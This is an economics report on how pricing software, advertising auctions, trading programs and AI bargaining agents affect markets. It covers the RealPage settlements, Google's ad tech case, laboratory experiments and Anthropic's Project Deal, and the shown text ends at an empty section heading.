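Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that coordination can't raise rents much because apartment buildings have so few empty units. A full building can't take tenants who leave a neighbouring one, so the two compete little even without coordination. Average US occupancy was 94.3 percent in February 2026. Two of the four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

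The model in *Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* also predicts that sharing occupancy data can lower rents. A landlord who sees that rivals have many empty apartments will cut its rent, and the rivals will respond. Better forecasts help too, because a landlord who is less uncertain about future demand has less reason to keep an apartment empty while waiting for a better offer.

Full buildings are a reasonable explanation for an estimated markup of only about 1.5 percent of rent, but they don't show that the markup is zero. Buildings using the software also had more vacancies than the national average suggests, with an average occupancy of 91.6 percent in Calder-Wang and Kim's data. Doane and colleagues doubt that so small a gain would be worth the trouble of colluding, but their argument is less persuasive if landlords get the gain simply by following recommendations they already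 pay for.

### Tenants and landlords outside the system

If landlords with the software set rents together, some of their tenants look for homes elsewhere, which lets landlords without the software raise their own tenants' rents too. The Council expects this effect, as do Calder-Wang and Kim, but neither study measured it, so their totals may be too low. The effect could be large, because about 36 million US rental homes are priced without the software. An increase of $3 a month on each would add up to more than the whole $1.26 billion. Many of these homes don't compete with the affected apartments, though, so the average increase could be much smaller.

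If the software only helps landlords respond to demand, its effect on rents changes with the economy. Tenants of landlords who use it pay less in a recession and more in a recovery, while landlords without it have too many empty apartments in a recession and charge too little in a recovery. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that from 2016 to 2019, landlords without the software charged 71 percent of their most profitable markup. Their tenants benefited because these landlords were slow to raise rents. If pooled information affects rents without collusion, whether rents rise or fall again depends on what landlords learn about demand.

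The model by Doane and colleagues gives the most favourable result for tenants. In it, landlords who share occupancy data compete harder, so their own tenants pay less. Other landlords would have to cut their rents or lose tenants, and those cuts would help their tenants too.

### What the settlement changes

The proposed federal settlement of November 2025 lets RealPage keep selling rent-setting software, but the software may no longer use competitors' unpublished data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may still train its models on such data that is at least 12 months old, but the models can't estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited rent decreases and accept a court-appointed monitor. It pays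 no fine and admits no wrongdoing.

A federal court has to approve such a settlement after the public has had a chance to comment. The Justice Department received eight comments, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026). One of them, the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), argues that the complaint in effect describes RealPage as an "algorithmic cartel manager". Perlman (2026) reports in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government told the court the settlement fully resolves the problem.

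In July 2026, the Justice Department filed a proposed judgment for Willow Bridge that refers to the RealPage judgment as "entered". This suggests that the court has approved the RealPage judgment, though the wording may have anticipated approval. Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments, accepted stricter limits. It can't use software trained on other landlords' unpublished data, however old, or software that pools data from the different owners whose buildings the company manages.

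Doane and colleagues object that the RealPage settlement removes the current, local data that could make landlords compete harder. But landlords can still set rents using their own vacancies, so they keep some ability to respond to demand.

A more serious concern is that the limits on data may not end joint pricing. According to the Justice Department's complaint, LRO did not need the same kind or amount of competitors' unpublished data as YieldStar. Yet the test also favoured joint pricing among LRO's users. If that result is right, landlords may be able to price together through shared software without sharing much confidential data. All the estimates of tenants' costs use rents from before the settlement, so they can't show whether it has worked.

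Some states are still suing RealPage and have asked the court to reject its argument that the federal settlement leaves them with no case, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Strupp reports that the private settlements of renters' claims against RealPage and many of the largest landlords total nearly $360 million. Spread over 4.2 million apartments, that would be about $86 each, or less than four months of a $25 monthly markup.

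## Automated advertising auctions

In online advertising, both buyers and sellers use automated intermediaries, whereas RealPage's software worked only for landlords. When a news site shows an advertisement, one program bids for the advertiser, another sells the site's ad space, and a third runs the auction between them. The firms behind these programs usually keep a share of what the advertiser pays, and Google owns a leading product at every stage.

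### One dollar on its way to a news site

Google sells the space beside its own search results directly, but many other websites reach advertisers through a longer chain of intermediaries. When someone opens a news article, the publisher's selling tool offers the empty space to one or more exchanges. Each exchange sends a description of the page and the reader to buying tools, which bid for their advertisers. The exchange picks a winning bid, the selling tool compares it with offers from elsewhere, and the advertisement appears as the page loads. Each display of an advertisement is called an impression, and prices are usually quoted per thousand impressions.

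Suppose an advertiser spends a dollar. Its agency keeps 5 cents and the buying tool takes 10 cents. The exchange takes 20 percent of the remaining 85 cents, or 17 cents, and the selling tool takes 3 cents. The publisher receives 65 cents.

Such fees are mostly transfers, but they can also change which advertiser wins the space. An advertiser willing to spend $5 on a thousand impressions through this chain can deliver at most $3.25 to the publisher. A second advertiser that offers the publisher $4 directly would win, even though the impressions are worth a dollar less to it than to the first.

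### What the auditors could trace

ISBA, the British advertisers' trade body, and the accounting firm PwC published their first audit of this chain in 2020. AdExchanger reports that publishers received 51 percent of what advertisers spent. According to Digiday's *‘Unknown delta’*, agencies and technology companies took 34 percent in disclosed fees, and the auditors could not attribute the remaining 15 percent to anyone.

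ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study*, which covered 11 major advertisers and 1.3 billion impressions, found that untraceable spending had fallen to 3 percent and that the proportion of spending that reached publishers had risen by 8 percent. Some of the newly traceable money may have gone to fees that nobody could identify before, rather than to publishers.

The auditors matched 58 percent of impressions across the companies' records, up from 12 percent. But critics cited by Mi3 say the main companies in the chain still can't match 96 percent of impressions from end to end. The two figures seem inconsistent unless the critics also count impressions for which the auditors had no usable records.

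In the United States, the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) measures how much advertising spending buys what it considers effective impressions. Its first study, in 2023, followed $123 million of spending by 21 marketers. Of each dollar that entered a buying tool, 36 cents bought effective impressions and 29 cents went on transaction costs, mainly the fees of buying and selling tools. The remaining 35 cents bought advertisements that nobody could see, that auditors could not measure, that bots loaded, or that ran on "made for advertising" sites, which exist mainly to carry advertisements.

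By this breakdown, about 71 cents was left after the tools' fees, so the 36 cents is not the publishers' share. Roughly half of the 71 cents paid for poor or unmeasurable impressions, which were largely a waste for the advertiser but still income for whoever runs the sites. The ANA's percentages can't be compared directly with those in ISBA's 2020 audit, because the ANA starts counting when money enters the buying tool, whereas ISBA's figures include agency fees.

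In the ANA's latest quarterly figures (2026), 45.1 percent of spending went to impressions that were measurable, viewable, free of fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites. That was a record for the index, up from 43.3 percent in the previous quarter and 39 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

The ANA's figure for websites and mobile devices alone rose from 36 percent in 2023 to 47.1 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In a press release, the ANA (2025) describes this as the share of spending that reaches publishers, but the 36 percent counted only effective impressions. The improvement probably reflects both lower fees and better choices of where to advertise. Fees for selling tools fell by nearly two percentage points that quarter, while the cost of data in buying tools grew.

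### Paying your own bid or the runner-up's

Suppose three advertisers value a thousand impressions at $4, $3 and $1. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their full value, the first wins and pays $3. It has no reason to bid less than $4, because a lower bid would not reduce the price and might lose the auction.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser that values an ad slot at $4 gains nothing by winning with a $4 bid. If the next-highest bid is $3, it would do best to bid just above that, but it has to guess what the others will bid. Bidding below one's value is called bid shading, and software with data from millions of auctions should be better at it than a shopkeeper. Google's exchange changed from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019.

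An example with two advertisers shows how much a slow one can lose. Each advertiser's value for a thousand impressions is equally likely to be anything from zero to $6, and neither knows the other's value. In a first-price auction, each does best to bid half its value if the other does the same. In the table's last column, the slow advertiser still bids its full value, as it would in a second-price auction. The amounts are averages per auction.

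| | Second-price, both bid full value | First-price, both shade | First-price, only the fast one shades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow advertiser's gain | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Fast advertiser's gain | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Publisher's revenue | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.25 |
| Total | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.75 |

If everyone adjusts, the two rules divide the money the same way. If the slow advertiser doesn't adjust, it pays exactly what the space is worth to it whenever it wins. Its fast rival is also worse off because it now faces higher bids. The publisher gains $1.25, and 25 cents of value is lost because the space sometimes goes to the advertiser that values it less.

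Software that shades bids correctly would be worth up to a dollar per auction to the slow advertiser. Most of that dollar would come from the publisher, so a program that helps a slow buyer can hurt the seller without reducing anyone's fee.

### When rivals hire the same bidder

A second-price auction protects an advertiser who doesn't know what others will bid, but the seller can lose revenue if one agency bids for several advertisers. *From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti 2019, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021) gives an example with bids of $4, $3 and $1. If each advertiser uses a different agency, the winner pays Google $3. If one agency represents the top two, it can withhold the $3 bid, so the same advertiser wins but pays only $1.

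Google loses $2, and the advertiser willing to pay $3 loses nothing, because it was not going to win anyway. Whether the winner gets the whole $2 depends on its contract with the agency. An agency that charged the winner $3, the price if the clients had bid independently, would keep the $2.

Agencies can also divide up keywords, the search terms on which advertisers bid. Three competing brands might all save money if each bid only on its own name, but each is tempted to advertise beside search results for the others. It would be illegal for the brands to agree to stop, but according to Decarolis and Rovigatti, an agency can legally make the same division independently. Consumers may then bear some of the cost along with Google, since someone who searches for one brand is less likely to see a cheaper rival.

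To find out how much Google loses, the researchers identified the agencies of the 6,000 largest US online advertisers. Most agencies belonged to one of seven large networks, such as WPP and Omnicom, and the four largest networks handled about 70 percent of search volume between 2014 and 2017. The data cover nearly 40 million keyword auctions and include the average price per click for each keyword, but not the individual bids.

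An increase in concentration matters only among advertisers that would otherwise bid against each other, so the researchers had to define markets much smaller than an industry. They used software to group keywords by meaning, then split each group by which advertisers tended to appear on the same keywords.

Comparing concentrated and less concentrated markets could mislead, because a surge in a product's popularity might change both Google's revenue and the mix of agencies. The study therefore used the networks' 21 acquisitions and 2 sales of agencies as an instrument for concentration. When a network bought an agency, concentration changed in many keyword markets at once, and each market was too small to have prompted the deal.

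They measured concentration by adding up the squares of the networks' percentage market shares. If networks with 10 and 12 percent of a market merge, this index rises by 2 × 10 × 12 = 240 points. In markets affected by a merger, the index rose by an average of 245 points, and they estimated that this increase reduced Google's revenue by 11.3 percent. The price per click fell, but concentration had no clear link with the number of keywords or searches.

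This is good evidence that large buyers can win back some of a dominant platform's revenue, but weaker evidence that agencies hold back their clients' bids, because a merged network may also have more data, better software or more bargaining power. The study measures Google's lost revenue, so it doesn't show how agencies and their clients divided the saving.

The estimate is also for the short run. Decarolis and Rovigatti discuss how Google might respond by raising minimum prices, offering fewer advertising slots or trying to bypass agencies. In the three-bidder example, a minimum price of $2.50 would recover $1.50 of the lost $2, but the space would stay empty whenever no bidder valued it that highly.

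### How Google favoured its own exchange

Google has a much stronger position in display advertising because it runs the auctions and supplies tools to both advertisers and publishers. Smaller advertisers mostly buy through AdWords (now called Google Ads) and larger ones through DV360. Google's exchange is AdX, and publishers sell through a tool still widely known by its old name, DFP.

In April 2025, a federal court in Virginia found that Google had illegal monopolies in ad exchanges and publishers' selling tools, and had unlawfully tied its exchange, AdX, to its publisher tool, DFP. Judge Leonie Brinkema's opinion treated AdX's fee, about 20 percent of each sale, as evidence of monopoly power because Google had kept it at that level for years without losing its position. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) lists First Look, Last Look and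 Unified Pricing Rules among the policies at issue in the case.

First Look let AdX buy a space before other exchanges had bid on it. Suppose a publisher usually earned $2 from those exchanges, and a buyer on AdX offered $2.10. AdX got the space even if a buyer on another exchange would have paid $3 for it.

Under Last Look, AdX saw the best outside bid before it completed its own auction. Suppose an advertiser on another exchange valued the ad space at $3.80 and bid $3.00 to leave itself some profit. An AdX buyer that valued the space at only $3.20 could win it for $3.01, and the outside bidder had no chance to respond. Google could do this without faster computers because it controlled the order in which bids arrived, much as a block builder controls the order of transactions on Ethereum.

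Publishers could defend themselves by setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. Google removed that option in 2019 with its Unified Pricing Rules. Montoya writes that such policies helped Google overcharge publishers and gave it control over how they priced their ad space.

On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reports that the order set a 30-day deadline for a final judgment. Her full opinion, unsealed later that month, held that a break-up would be too complex and that rules on data and compatibility would serve the same purpose. Montoya adds that she criticized the plaintiffs for not having a buyer ready and thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway.

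Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges, according to the Department of Justice (2026). AdX must also submit real-time bids to competing selling tools, and Google has agreed to disclose how its auctions work. AdWords may no longer favour Google's own exchange when it bids, unless this serves an advertiser's goal for return on spending. The rules last six years instead of the fifteen the plaintiffs wanted, and the data-sharing and compatibility orders don't cover DV360.

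If these rules work, they should put pressure on AdX to lower its fee. When an AdWords advertiser bids $4, a publisher keeps $3.20 through AdX, which takes 20 percent, but would keep $3.60 if it could receive the same bid through an exchange that charges 10 percent. In the past, publishers had little choice but to use AdX because it had exclusive access to much of the demand from AdWords advertisers.

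In mid-September, the Justice Department said it was still reviewing its options. The European Commission had fined Google €2.95 billion over similar conduct a year earlier. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the Commission objected that DFP unfairly favoured AdX over competing exchanges in the bidding, and that Google Ads sent most of its advertisers' bids there. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission, unlike the American judge, considers selling part of the business the only effective remedy.

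### Bidding to a budget or a target

With autobidding, an advertiser sets a daily budget or a target return, and software chooses the bids. If a shop with a small budget bids what each click is worth, its money may run out by noon. The software therefore usually scales down all of the shop's bids so that the budget lasts, which is called pacing.

Suppose a bicycle shop has $7 to spend in a day and competes with a large chain in second-price auctions. A click from a morning search for tyres is worth $6 to the shop and $4 to the chain. A click from an afternoon search for touring bikes is worth $10 to the shop and $5 to the chain. The shop should win both, but that would cost $9.

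If the shop bids each click's full value by hand, it wins the morning click for $4. It then has only $3 left for the afternoon, so the chain wins the more valuable click. Pacing software might instead bid 60 percent of each click's value, which means it loses the morning click with a bid of $3.60 and wins the afternoon click with a bid of $6.

| | Shop bids by hand | Shop uses pacing software | Shop has enough money |
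|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of morning click | Shop | Chain | Shop |
| Winner of afternoon click | Chain | Shop | Shop |
| Shop's gain | $2.00 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| Chain's gain | $2.00 | $0.40 | $0 |
| Platform's revenue | $7.00 | $8.60 | $9.00 |
| Total | $11.00 | $14.00 | $16.00 |

The shop's $7 will not buy both clicks, so even with the software the morning click goes to the chain, although it is worth $2 more to the shop. The software still saved $3 of value that careless manual bidding would have lost. The shop and the platform gained, partly at the expense of the chain, which had benefited when the shop ran out of money. Decarolis and Rovigatti cite earlier work in which Balseiro and Candogan also credit intermediaries with managing clients' budgets more efficiently.

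A target return can cause misallocation even when nobody is short of money. Suppose the chain tells its software to win as many sales as possible while earning at least $2 in sales per dollar of advertising. If one click costs $5 and brings in $40 of sales, the software can then pay $10 for a click that brings in only $6, because the two clicks together still bring in $46 for $15 of spending, or about $3 per dollar.

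If the bicycle shop bid $10 for that second click because it expected to earn $10 from it, the click went to the wrong advertiser. The chain paid the platform $10 for a click worth at most $6 to it, and at least $4 of value was lost. An advertiser could avoid this by requiring each additional click to earn at least its price, but in a report that shows only the average return, the bad purchase will look like part of a success.

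### Small advertisers and the platform's own tool

An agency that bids for several advertisers in a second-price auction has a reason to lower their losing bids, while a platform that supplies bidding software has a reason to raise losing bids. In the budget example, the software could have bid 66 percent of each click's value to the shop instead of 60 percent. The shop would still have lost the morning click and won the afternoon one for the same $5. But the chain would have paid the platform $3.96 for the morning click instead of $3.60.

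The shop would have no reason to complain, or even to notice. But if the chain used the same tool, the prices the shop pays for ads could rise in the same way. This shows only that the platform has an incentive to raise prices, since a platform that overcharged its advertisers might lose them to competitors. Decarolis told the American Economic Association that supplying bidding tools directly could help platforms keep their monopoly power, and that regulators should watch such moves.

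Field evidence on small advertisers is scarce. The British auditors worked with major brands, and Decarolis and Rovigatti started with the largest US advertisers, so neither study can show how small shops that bid by hand compare with those that use the platform's tool. The simplest fair test would randomly assign small shops to different tools and compare their profits, including those from sales they would have made without advertising.

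The closest evidence comes from differences among the ANA's advertisers. In the first quarter of 2026, the better-performing group turned 54.0 percent of its spending into qualified impressions and the weaker group 32.1 percent, a difference of $219 per $1,000 spent. The ANA attributes the gap mainly to quality rather than cost, and its chief executive credits active management. All of these advertisers could buy fast software, so the gap probably reflects skill and attention more than reaction speed.

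But the groups are defined by their performance, so some gap between them is guaranteed. The figures also cover nothing after the impression, so they don't show whether an advertiser that reached many real people on respectable websites sold them anything.

### From the exchange fee to the shop price

Publishers probably bear more of an exchange's fee than advertisers do, because a news site has advertising space to fill whenever someone reads an article, while an advertiser can move its money to social media or television. Montoya reads Judge Brinkema's opinion as suggesting that publishers suffered the most harm.

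Suppose a shop spends $25 on advertising for each $500 bicycle it sells, and buys all of it through an exchange whose fee falls from 20 to 10 percent. The exchange earns $2.50 less per bicycle. If advertisers respond to price four times as strongly as publishers, then under the usual pass-through formula publishers get $2 of this and the shop gets 50 cents. If the shop passes on half of its saving, the price of the bicycle falls by 25 cents.

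Both rates are assumptions. The audits trace fees but don't measure how advertisers' or publishers' prices respond when a fee changes, and they don't cover retail prices. Macpherson (2026), policy director at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* that Google's dominance has raised the prices of goods and services. Such an increase is plausible because advertising is a cost of selling, but Macpherson assumes that sellers pass the cost on to shoppers and doesn't measure whether they do.

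The same gap affects any claim that shoppers gain from powerful agencies. Google's 11.3 percent loss is an estimate from data, but Decarolis and Rovigatti did not measure whether agencies pass their savings to advertisers or whether advertisers pass them on to customers. Both would have to happen for the savings to lower shop prices.

The shop may not change its prices at all if it has a fixed monthly advertising budget, because it would spend any saving on more advertisements. Some of these might tell people about a bicycle they would be glad to find, while others would only draw customers away from a nearby shop, which might have to advertise more to win them back. Readers could also gain if publishers spent their $2 on better journalism, or see no difference if the owners kept it.

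## Experiments that put people and programs in one market

Researchers who run a laboratory market know the value of the trades that people miss, which they couldn't learn from an audit of advertising spending. They can also slow the programs down, or not tell people that they are trading with programs, which helps separate the effects of speed, skill and knowing that one faces a machine.

### Six people and six programs

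In 2001, researchers at IBM put people and trading programs in the same continuous market for the first time. Foresight Institute's *Software agents make better commodities traders* reports that six programs traded with six people, with half of the traders buying and half selling. Each had a private limit, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept without making a loss.

*Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* (De Luca, Szostek and colleagues, 2011), a review for the UK government, describes the two programs that IBM used. The simpler one, ZIP, adds a profit margin to its limit. A ZIP seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10 percent asks for $2.20, then adjusts the margin as other traders' orders succeed or fail. The other, MGD, uses recent activity to estimate the chance that someone will accept each possible price. If it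 has a 50 percent chance of making 30 cents and a 90 percent chance of making 20 cents, it tries for the 20, because that is worth 18 cents on average and trying for the 30 is worth 15.

People earned 87.6 percent of what they would have made if every trade had happened at the price where supply equals demand, and the programs earned 102.6 percent. A group can exceed 100 percent by buying below that price or selling above it, at other traders' expense.

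Only about a quarter of the people's shortfall went to the programs. Judging by average earnings, people made about 1,040 points less than they would have at that price, while the programs made about 260 more. The rest was lost because some worthwhile trades didn't happen or the wrong traders made them. *Agent-Human Interactions in the Continuous Double Auction* (Das, Hanson and colleagues, 2001) describes this loss as unexpected, because markets made up entirely of people or entirely of programs had come close to perfect efficiency.

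In five of the six experiments, the programs acted about once a second or whenever someone made an offer. In the other, they acted about every five seconds or after a trade. The programs beat the people in all six, so fast reactions probably don't explain their whole advantage, but one experiment with slow programs is weak evidence.

De Luca and Cliff reproduced the programs' victory ten years later, but people won in some later experiments. *Why Robots Failed* suggests that people won because the trading software let them manage several orders at once but limited each program to one. If so, the people's advantage came from the experiment's rules rather than from better judgement. *Modelling financial markets using human-agent experiments* warns that results can change dramatically depending on whether traders take turns or can act at any moment.

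### Who gains when news arrives

The traders' limits in the IBM experiments didn't depend on news, so the programs had no announcements to react to. In *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023) added public news that arrived during trading and changed what an asset was worth. Some participants valued the asset more than others, so they could all gain by trading. In each market, one trader, either a person or one of two kinds of program, had more cash and assets than the rest.

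| Who played the large trader | Share of possible gains realized | Average earnings of the people |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 35% | |
| A program that posts offers | 60% | About the same |
| A program that accepts offers | 43% | Lower |

The program that posted offers narrowed the bid-ask spread and helped the asset reach those who valued it most, but it kept almost all of the extra gain. An analyst who looked only at the spread would have wrongly concluded that people were better off. If several such programs had competed, they might have had to pass more of the gain on to people.

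The program that accepted offers traded against people's stale quotes before they could react to the news. The difference between 43 and 35 percent was too small to count as an improvement, so the program's profits came mostly from the people. It also earned 49 percent more than the program that posted offers, so a firm choosing between the two would prefer it even though it did less for the market as a whole.

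The programs also narrowed the earnings gap between people who scored high and people who scored low on a short reasoning test that Corgnet and colleagues gave them. The median high scorer earned 15 percent more than the median low scorer in markets without programs, but only 6 percent more in markets with them. Low scorers earned more when programs were present, and high scorers earned less. More accurate prices may have protected low scorers from bad trades that high scorers would otherwise have profited from.

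### Deciding whether to buy speed

In both of these studies, the researchers chose how fast the programs were. In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading* (2019, published in a journal in 2020), Aldrich and López Vargas instead let people decide whether to pay for speed, to test the arms-race model by Budish, Cramton and Shim. Each of the 24 markets had six people, who acted as trading firms for eight four-minute periods.

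Everyone could see the asset's value, which jumped at random moments. Participants could have a program post offers around that value, have it trade against others' outdated offers, or stay out. Messages took half a second to reach the exchange, or a tenth of a second for participants who paid for a faster connection. Simulated investors each bought or sold one unit immediately at the best price. Half of the markets traded continuously, and the others held a batch auction every three seconds.

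The table gives averages for three kinds of market. Spreads are in laboratory currency, in which one unit was worth 50 cents.

| Market | Trading system | Firms sniping | Firms buying speed | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Continuous | 31% | 56% | 0.23 |
| | Batch | 21% | 20% | 0.10 |
| Frequent jumps, few investors | Continuous | 58% | 69% | 0.68 |
| | Batch | 15% | 32% | 0.18 |
| Frequent jumps, more investors | Continuous | 50% | 69% | 0.71 |
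| | Batch | 14% | 21% | 0.15 |

The model predicts that in a continuous market five of the six firms will snipe and all six will buy speed, and that in a batch auction none will do either. People's behavior differed between the two markets in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. The spread under batching could not fall to the predicted zero because the software didn't allow spreads below 0.1.

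These averages also show roughly where the investors' money went. In the calm continuous market, about 80 investors arrived in each period and each paid half the spread, for a total of about 9 units. The six firms spent about 8 units on speed, so nearly all of this money was wasted on faster connections. With batch auctions, investors paid at most 4 units and firms spent about 3 on speed. In the continuous market with more investors and frequent jumps, investors paid about 43 units. Firms spent only about 22 of these on speed and kept much of the rest as profit.

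The auctions were less protective than the ones Budish and colleagues proposed. The fast firms' lead of 0.4 seconds was 13 percent of the interval between auctions, compared with a thousandth in the earlier example of a tenth-of-a-second auction. In other ways the experiment favoured batching, since its investors never minded waiting and never left because of a wide spread.

The results are therefore good evidence that people respond to the incentives in the model, but weaker evidence that the model describes real exchanges. Batching cut spreads by 54 to 79 percent in the laboratory, while Taiwan's move away from batching raised effective spreads by only about 5 percent.

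### What people believe about their opponent

People may also behave differently simply because they know a program is present. De Luca, Szostek and colleagues describe an experiment by Grossklags and Schmidt with 18 sessions, a third of them without programs. In the rest, programs followed a simple arbitrage strategy, and only half of the groups were told about them. The market became more efficient when people knew about the programs, but was less efficient than a market without programs when they didn't. Since the programs used the same strategy either way, the difference seems to come from how people reacted to the information. However, results varied a lot between sessions, and Grossklags and Schmidt warned against relying on single sessions.

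In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, Ferraz and Houf (2026) tested the effect of such information on 1,395 people in the UK. Two players bid for a prize of 100 points, and each bid had to be 5 points above the highest so far. Both paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize. Only the player who was behind could end the round, either by conceding or by doing nothing for ten seconds.

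These rules tempt people to bid more than the prize is worth. A player who has bid 95 against a rival's 100 loses 95 points by giving up, but would lose only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The rival then faces the same choice.

Each pair played 30 rounds. The opponent was another person, a program trained to imitate people, or a program trained to favour the choices that had earned people the most. The researchers also varied how they described the opponent, always truthfully. They told some people exactly what they faced, others that it was one of two types, and the rest only that they had "an opponent". Comparing these groups separates the effect of the opponent from the effect of its description.

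The median price (the winning bid) was 56.2 points when there was no description and the opponent was human. The table shows how each change affected this price.

| Change | Effect on median price, in points |
|---|---|
| Facing either program instead of a person | −9.3 |
| Reading that the opponent was or might be a person | +6.7 |
| Reading that it was or might be an AI "trained to play optimally" | −8.8 |
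| Reading that it was or might be "an AI", with no detail | No clear effect |
| Reading that it was or might be an AI "trained to imitate humans" | No clear effect |

Fast reactions did not cause the lower prices against programs. Ferraz and Houf had trained the programs to bid at a human pace, and the programs were slower than people, typically taking 1.07 seconds to bid compared with 0.68.

Although prices were lower, both players finished with positive earnings in only 5.1 percent of pairs with a program, compared with 14.9 percent of human pairs. Two people sometimes reached a truce in which they took turns winning at low prices. The programs had few examples of a truce to learn from, because both players finished ahead in only 28 of the 206 human pairs in their training data. They also never conceded when they were only one step behind. Other programs might do better, and Ferraz and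 Houf cite earlier work in which machines designed to cooperate did so.

A truce helps the bidders, but in a real auction the seller would earn less. A similar truce between two shops would raise prices for their customers. The people on the other side of the market could therefore benefit from a program that cooperates poorly with its rivals.

The effect of the descriptions is harder to explain. Of the people who had read that their opponent was definitely human, 61 percent guessed afterwards that it was an AI. They may have believed the description while playing, or the mention of a person may have made them more competitive whether they believed it or not. Each combination of description and possible opponents also ran in a separate session, so differences between sessions could explain some of the effect.

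### Playing for 20 pence

The prize in this game was worth 20 pence, so facing a program lowered the typical price by less than 2 pence. Players also couldn't lose their own money, so someone whose total was far below zero could keep bidding at no risk. This may have encouraged more reckless bids than people would make with their own savings.

The length of the experiment matters too, because researchers who stopped after one round would have concluded that programs raise prices rather than lower them. In the first round, the median price was about 75 points against programs and 47 between people. By the fourth round, prices against programs had fallen below those between people.

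Short sessions also make speed unusually easy to buy. A participant in Aldrich and López Vargas's experiment could buy a faster connection for a few seconds and then cancel it. A firm that has laid a cable can't get its money back if competing on speed turns out to be unprofitable, so it has a stronger reason to continue.

### The last five seconds on eBay

eBay auctions provide a test with real buyers and sellers. Sniping on eBay means bidding in the last few seconds and is unrelated to the sniping of stale quotes. These are roughly second-price auctions, so bidding late would bring no advantage if everyone entered their true maximum straight away.

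But some people enter a low bid and raise it only when someone outbids them. Suppose such a person would pay up to $14 for a DVD and has bid $10, while a rival would pay $12. If the rival bids $12 early, the first bidder has time to raise the bid and wins for about $12. If a program places the rival's bid in the last seconds, the rival wins for about $10. The first bidder misses a gain of $2, the seller receives $2 less, and the rival gains $2. Together the three are $2 worse off because the DVD went to someone who valued it less.

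Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, measured the advantage of bidding late in 566 auctions of new DVDs. They decided in advance what each film was worth to them and bid that amount, less shipping. They alternated between bidding on the first day and using a service that bid in the last five seconds.

Late bids won 52.6 percent of the time and early bids 47.6 percent. The average gain per auction, counting lost auctions as zero, was $1.41 for late bids and $1.25 for early ones. After the researchers adjusted for differences between auctions, the advantage of bidding late was 18 cents, or just over 1 percent of what an average DVD was worth to them.

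The advantage of bidding late was small because early bids discouraged competitors. Many sellers were auctioning the same films, so people could look for an auction that nobody else had bid on. Seven or more rivals took part in 45 of the 272 auctions with late bids, but in only 7 of the 294 with early ones. Ely and Hossain argue that free entry also keeps the advantage small, since more people would bid late if the advantage were much larger.

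### Bidders who don't come back

The 18 cents excludes any later effects on losing bidders. A bidder who has led for days may expect to win, then lose in the final seconds with no time to respond. Backus, Blake and colleagues found that each extra day in the lead before a loss like this made a bidder 6 percentage points more likely to leave.

Time in the lead had no such effect on losing bidders who had seen competing bids early. This suggests that the disappointed bidders were reacting to suddenly losing an auction they had expected to win. Time in the lead also affected experienced bidders less, so newcomers are more likely to be driven away.

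By this estimate, someone who loses abruptly after five days in the lead is 18 percentage points more likely to leave than someone who loses after two. The money lost is harder to estimate because it depends on what those people would have bought and whether they find it elsewhere. Future sellers bear part of the cost, since each departure leaves them with one fewer bidder, but the person who won by bidding in the last few seconds pays none of it.

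## AI agents that buy, sell and bargain for people

Someone whose AI agent sells a bicycle too cheaply may never find out, because they see only the price the agent accepted, whereas a bidder who loses an eBay auction in the last five seconds knows they lost. Much of the evidence on such agents comes from simulations without people. An important exception is *Project Deal* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, whose employees let agents trade their belongings for them.

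### Four copies of one office market

In December 2025, 69 volunteers in Anthropic's San Francisco office each received $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Each volunteer's answers became their agent's instructions. The agents posted offers in the company's messaging software and bargained in ordinary language. The volunteers could not step in or approve a deal.

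Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one copy, an all-Opus market, was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods. Participants answered a survey about all four markets before they learned which one was real and that the models differed.

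| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The price estimates come from comparing the same item across markets. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was the seller's agent and $65 when Opus was.

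Haiku was assigned at random, so differences in people's belongings are unlikely to explain the gap. The software also called on agents in random order, so neither model could gain by answering first. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent's skill affects results even when speed gives no advantage. The price effects are less certain than the random assignment suggests, because the agents chose their own trading partners. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 effect comes from better searching rather than better bargaining.

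### Twenty trades with the weaker agent

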